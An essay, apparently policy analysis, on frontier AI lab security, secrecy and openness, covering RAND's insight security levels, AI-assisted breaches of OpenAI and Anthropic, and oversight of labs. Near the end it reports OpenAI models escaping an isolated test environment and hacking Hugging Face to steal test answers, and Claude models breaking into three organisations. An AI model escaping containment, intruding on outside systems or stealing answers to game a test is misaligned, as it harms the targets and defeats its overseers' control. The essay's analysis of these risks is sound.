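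The low cost of the breach is worrying. Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI, Kanchwala reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, and OpenAI paid it a reward of $6,500. The breach took no more money or time than RAND assigns to OC2, a single professional hacker making a moderate effort, though it may have taken more skill. A thief would not have stopped at a harmless change, as Hacktron did, and internal code is one of the places where labs write down algorithmic insights.

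Cathedral, a months-old security company founded by former staff of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, announced in October that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

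Anthropic replied that Cathedral had reached only a limited set of systems, and no source code, weights or customer conversations. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The companies disagree about whether Cathedral overstated the danger and whether it disclosed all of its testing.

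Anthropic's reply is more reassuring about weights than about ideas. Staff discuss research in messages and meetings, so an intruder with access to those discussions may not need the source code. Pay details would help a rival decide whom to recruit and how much to offer. Outsiders cannot tell whether the messages revealed anything important without knowing what they contained.

Also in October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026). The accusation is unproven, and the engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. If it is true, OpenAI's finding about the weights is little comfort, because a hidden microphone picks up conversations.

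### RAND's levels for protecting insights

RAND extended its security scale for model weights to cover research insights. Its researchers consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and listed 44 ways to obtain an insight without permission. Most come from the earlier study of weights, but six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, recruiting former employees, and getting a researcher to reveal information in conversation.

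The experts rated the use of human sources as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs (OC1). An amateur can't run a spy ring, but many leaks need very little from the attacker, as when a researcher says too much at a conference or a company forgets to close a former employee's account. As in the study of weights, these ratings are opinions.

RAND also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a conversation at a party. A lab therefore cannot rely on guarding a few large files to protect its ideas.

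The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. A lab also needs suitable protection for the weights, because they can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

| Level | Main additions | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Better monitoring of important devices and networks | Very small |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; OPSEC training; exit procedures for leavers | Small |
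| ISL3 | Formal compartments with access lists; insider-threat programme; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; two-person access to the most sensitive insights; soundproof and shielded rooms | Remote work only from approved places; strict travel rules; staff report relationships |
| ISL5 | No one works in more than one top compartment; isolated buildings; government-style clearances | No remote work on insights; travel restrictions; living quarters on site |

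Compartmentalisation is the main defence at the higher levels. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know it, a leak that year is almost certain. If 50 know it, the chance is about 39 percent, rising to 63 percent over two years. Vetting and monitoring that cut each person's risk to 0.1 percent would reduce the two-year figure to about 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but if the real risks are similar, even Aschenbrenner's few dozen people probably could not keep a secret for long without careful vetting as well.

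Small compartments are hard to maintain. RAND notes that many techniques are useful only if a lab shares them widely with the engineers who have to apply them, and that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. An AI coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may also expose one team's secrets to another. At ISL4, a lab would stop using AI coding assistants that run on outside systems.

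RAND thinks frontier labs can probably begin on the first three levels now. ISL3 includes a measure against people looking in through the windows, which would be an inexpensive way to address Aschenbrenner's complaint. ISL4 and ISL5 are likely to "fundamentally reshape how organizations operate", and labs might need government help to reach them.

### Is the secrecy worth the slowdown?

Aschenbrenner argues that slower research is worth accepting, because the United States would have a better lead with 90 percent of normal progress kept secret than with full-speed progress that China steals immediately. A single lab might hesitate, because a 10 percent slowdown would put it behind its American competitors, so he wants all of them to accept the same restrictions. He also expects the government to impose a crackdown eventually, and thinks labs that have tightened security gradually will suffer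 less from it.

The logic holds if security is as bad as he describes and the restrictions work. In a less extreme case, rivals might obtain half of a lab's progress under loose security. If tighter security slows the lab by 10 percent, its lead still grows as long as rivals obtain less than about 44 percent, a modest requirement, because 0.9 × 0.56 is roughly 0.5. If the restrictions slow research by 40 percent, the rivals' share has to fall below about 17 percent. The lab may be unable to get it that low, because rivals will discover some of the ideas themselves or infer them from the product whatever the lab does.

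The 10 percent is Aschenbrenner's hypothetical figure, and it seems low for rules that include travel bans and on-site housing. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures were both expensive and necessary against the most capable states, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost for a particular organisation. That depends partly on how long an insight stays valuable, which RAND says can range from weeks to years. A lab could reasonably apply ISL3 across its research and save the harsher rules for the few techniques that leave no trace in the finished model and that competitors are unlikely to find soon.

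## Should AGI be built in secret?

There is a good case for keeping a model's weights and training methods secret, but a much weaker one for hiding what the model can do, what has gone wrong with it or that it exists. People who argue about "openness" are often talking about different items on this list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a developer can be open about some of them and closed about others.

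| What a lab might hide | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | People who would remove the model's limits can't get it | Outsiders can't inspect or adapt the model |
| Research methods | Rivals have to rediscover each idea | Labs duplicate work, and fewer people notice mistakes |
| Capabilities and risks | Rivals and spies know less about what is worth copying or stealing | Governments and the public can't prepare, or check claims about safety |
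| The project itself | Rivals, and legislators who might stop it, stay unaware | Nobody outside can object, and no agreement to slow down can cover it |

The rows overlap. When a lab announces a new ability, it also tells competitors that something works, as OpenAI did with o1.

### Does a secret lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to protect its lead partly so that it has time to be careful. In Situational Awareness, he says that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe, while a lead of one to two months would leave none. He also fears that stolen weights would spread new weapons to dozens of rogue states.

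Bostrom explains that some safety measures may only become possible once a system is nearly finished. If they take six months, a developer two years ahead can stop to complete them and still lead by eighteen months, but one that is a month ahead would end up five months behind, possibly behind someone who skipped the work. A lead also lets a developer accept a safe system that runs more slowly than an unsafe one. Sharing methods shrinks the leader's margin, which makes this kind of caution harder.

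All of this assumes that the leader will use the lead for safety, but American work on the atomic bomb continued after Allied investigators concluded in late 1944 that Germany did not have one. A lab may also misjudge how far ahead it is, because its rivals also keep secrets.

### The graphite story

Aschenbrenner's main precedent comes from 1940. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The leading candidates were graphite and heavy water. In Aschenbrenner's account, Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work, and Leo Szilard's appeals eventually kept him from publishing. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and had no American figure to check his result against. The Germans chose heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner says doomed their bomb project.

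The historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) supports much of this. Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But he says Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold it, and held it back only when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia University group, asked him to.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) rejects the idea that Bothe's error decided the matter. It recalculates the wartime measurements with modern data. The graphite Bothe tested had an absorption cross-section (a measure of how readily atoms capture neutrons) of about 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 for the graphite made for the first American reactor. Bothe had reported 9.2, about a fifth too high, but his graphite really was much worse. It contained more boron,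 a strong neutron absorber, than any graphite Fermi considered.

Bothe's more serious mistake was to blame the carbon itself. He put pure carbon at 7.5 millibarns, when the true figure is about 3.2. Fermi's unpublished value of 3.0 would have contradicted him, although Park and colleagues think Fermi came so close only because of errors in his own experiment. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron within months without Fermi's help, and a German army review acknowledged it in February 1942. The army still rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, and its steelworks needed the coke that remained. The Americans succeeded after finding an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and giving graphite production top wartime priority.

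This explanation fits the documents better than the claim that one secret was decisive. Some doubt remains, because an earlier American result could have made the Germans look harder for pure graphite. A Siemens manager said after the war that the company could have supplied a small quantity in 1940, but the Americans wanted 250 tons for their large-scale experiment.

Weart provides a better argument for secrecy. In the spring of 1939 Szilard and his friends asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. Leading British scientists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused and published an estimate of how many neutrons each split uranium atom releases. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began to support research.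 Joliot's paper showed other countries that the problem was worth working on, even though it didn't explain how to build a bomb.

American physicists did better in 1940, when Gregory Breit set up a committee, without government involvement, to screen papers on fission before publication. The committee sent sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates, so that authors would still get credit.

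Aschenbrenner also quotes Edward Teller's recollection that Niels Bohr insisted secrecy must never enter physics, but Bohr was more accommodating in practice. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, says Szilard's group enlisted Bohr's cooperation. Weart found a letter Bohr drafted asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back results. Bohr doubted that scientists could keep anything important from military experts. After the war his objection became political, and in a 1950 open letter to the United Nations he argued that countries would trust each other more if they opened up to one another.

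### The case for openness

Bostrom thought openness was mostly good in the short run, because code and ideas cost almost nothing to share and more people could use them. The effect is less certain over a somewhat longer period, because companies may invest less in research they cannot profit from exclusively, but they also duplicate less of each other's work. In the long run, he worried that openness would tighten the race to build advanced AI, but he weighed this against a lower risk that a small group would keep the benefits for itself.

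He also argued that outsiders might help more with safety than with performance, because developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe, and so can fool themselves more easily about safety. He therefore favoured openness about safety techniques, goals and governance. He was undecided about openness on capabilities, and most wary of sharing code and science shortly before advanced AI arrives. He was writing when the largest companies still published much of their work.

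Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025) explains why he changed his mind. He expects a company that builds AGI to hide it for months while using it to build something stronger. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. Company leaders and a few officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would hesitate to consult outside experts for fear of leaks. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system whose makers wrongly believe it has the aims they intended. If they did succeed in giving it those aims, he argues, a tiny group would gain unprecedented power.

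Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would achieve little because China would find out anyway. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, hid it from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He wants companies to commit to publishing their best internal test scores once their models reach certain benchmarks. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, publish their case that those models are safe, and let employees criticise that case publicly.

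Kokotajlo's point about spying does not apply to American competitors, which probably can't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so disclosure could speed them up. Giving 10,000 people access would also be incompatible with the isolated network in the draft SL5 standard, and it would give impostors a chance to collect outputs for distillation. Publishing test scores and safety arguments carries less risk. Kokotajlo says he is less sure of his specific policies than of his diagnosis.

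Much of the technology industry also wants model weights to be open. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter published by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argue that open-weight models lower costs, increase competition and let customers control their own systems. They say closed models can also fail or suffer breaches, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They admit that nobody can recall weights after release, but think defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

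The Center for AI Safety, in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), replies that attackers generally have the advantage. If someone used a model to make and release a deadly pathogen, another model could help develop a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready. Bostrom had also questioned whether having many AI systems would be safer, since systems built on the same open code might share a flaw.

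Both sides have commercial interests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the letter's original 25 signatories, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* describes them as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. Microsoft's list later grew to more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. The signatories do not ask for every model to be open, and they expect frontier-scale models to handle the hardest problems, so the letter gives little support for releasing the weights of an AGI.

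### Does the national-security argument create the race?

Some critics of *Situational Awareness* think its framing is itself dangerous. They draw on securitisation theory, which describes how leaders justify measures that normal politics would not allow by presenting an issue as a threat to survival. The political scientist Nathan Sears applied it in 2023 to cases including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. He found that the great powers tended to fail to deal with a threat to humanity when they treated it mainly as a national security contest. On this view, if Washington treats AGI as a weapon that China must not get first, Beijing has reason to do the same, and a pause or a joint project becomes harder to propose.

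Aschenbrenner would answer that the contest is coming anyway, and Kokotajlo, who disagrees with him about secrecy, also thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can. The historical evidence cannot settle this, because countries that already distrust each other are more likely both to use the language of national security and to fail to cooperate. The language may reflect that distrust more than it causes the failure. The critique is also compatible with guarding weights, which a government can require under ordinary law without declaring a race.

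### Does strict security slow safety research?

Secrecy almost certainly hinders safety research. Much of this research consists of testing and retraining the most capable model available, and strict rules limit who can do that. Researchers have to wait for approvals and cannot discuss results with people outside their compartment. The rules may most affect research on a model's internal workings, because it can produce large amounts of data that a lab won't allow out of a secure network in case they reveal the weights.

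Suppose a vital piece of safety work takes six months under light security, and strict rules cut its pace by 40 percent, so that it takes ten. A lab that stops to do this work then needs four more months of lead. Judged by lead time alone, the rules are worthwhile only if they prevent leaks that would have shortened its lead by more than four months. These figures are invented, and the real slowdown would vary with the type of research.

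Security also directly improves safety. Aschenbrenner calls it the first line of defence against an AI system that its makers cannot control, since barriers that stop thieves from taking a model can also stop the model from getting out. Limits on outgoing data are not enough, because an intruder who tampers with a model, or with the system that monitors it, might cause a disaster without stealing anything.

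### Can outsiders check a secretive lab?

Outsiders can only partly judge a lab's security unless the lab lets them see what it keeps from the public. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report blacks out caveats on six of the ten security controls it lists. Readers can tell that those controls have limits, but not whether the limits matter. Anthropic has objected that RAND rated its security without access to its internal systems. If the objection is fair, outsiders who rely on public information can be too harsh as well as too trusting.

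Outside specialists can still reach useful conclusions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed how much Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could help someone cause a chemical or biological catastrophe. According to the Center for AI Safety, it judged the risk "very low but not negligible" for known kinds of weapons, and low but with substantial uncertainty for new ones. Kokotajlo thinks his disclosure rules would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into studying a lab's models and safety claims. That range is a guess, but a lab would struggle to hire enough people to reach even the low end.

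The same month, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners have legal powers, while METR depends on Anthropic's consent.

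Evaluators also need staff to feel free to talk to them, since employees may know of undocumented problems. Kokotajlo wants employees to be able to post criticism of a lab's safety case without the company vetting it first.

Unvetted criticism from staff could accidentally reveal research methods, and a lab could use that risk as an excuse to silence critics. Staff therefore need written rules on what they may disclose, and someone outside the lab should be able to hear disputes.

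### The middle position and the unreleased model

Bostrom and Kokotajlo both favour partial openness. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, likewise separates technical information, such as code and data, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. Under partial openness, a lab would guard its weights and methods but disclose its models' capabilities, their risks and any serious incidents.

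This policy is hard to apply to a powerful model that a lab keeps for its own use. Labs usually publish safety information when they release a model, so they may publish none for a model they don't release. No customers use the model either, so nobody outside will notice if it misbehaves, unless it gets out of the lab.

The Center for AI Safety describes how, in July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models, including one it had not released, were responsible. They had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI did not realise for several days that they had escaped. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, in incidents going back to April.

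A duty to report incidents would not have helped while the companies were unaware of them, so it has to come with monitoring good enough to detect an escape and evaluators who can examine that monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows that a company can disclose an incident without revealing much to competitors. OpenAI reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways its existing tests missed, and that it paused internal access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A competitor could learn that OpenAI had such a model, but not how to build one.

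Even disclosing that much creates an indicator in the OPSEC sense, because spies can learn from it that there is something new to steal. A lab could reduce the problem by informing the government and its evaluators at once, telling the public after a short delay, and publishing the technical details of an escape only after closing the gap that allowed it. The delay has to be short because a lab that is automating its own research could build a much stronger model within months. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that the public typically heard of a new capability three to nine months after it appeared inside a lab.

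The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in 2026, would let the government suspend the internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials could not use that power if they did not know the model existed.

### Would a government project be safer?

RAND thinks labs would probably need state help to reach the highest level of security. An unnamed expert cited by Aschenbrenner thought only something close to a government project could bring China's chance of stealing AGI weights below 10 percent. American companies are also reluctant to accept slower research while they are racing each other, and a single national project would end that race.

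A national project would make independent checks harder. A company can report its problems to a government that does not own it, but when the government runs the project, the officials who receive a warning may be the people it embarrasses. Kokotajlo fears that a lab's leaders would bring the president in early, so that anyone who later exposed a problem would look like a traitor. A national project would therefore need reporting channels outside its chain of command. Congressional committees could receive regular reports, an inspector general with technical staff could investigate complaints, and scientists with security clearances but no stake in the project could test its models. Staff would need legal protection for using any of these channels, and the public would still need to know roughly what the models could do.

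Others have proposed an international project. Under a 2023 plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), one body would have the sole right to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else. This would address the race between countries, which a national project could make worse. The consortium would need inspectors whom all members trusted, and every additional member would give spies another way in. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed amid distrust between Washington and Moscow.

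Countries could also leave development with separate companies and agree on how fast it should proceed. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support work on the tools such an agreement would require. Each country would have to verify that the others were complying. Inspectors might do this without seeing weights or methods, but they would need to know which projects existed and roughly what each was doing.
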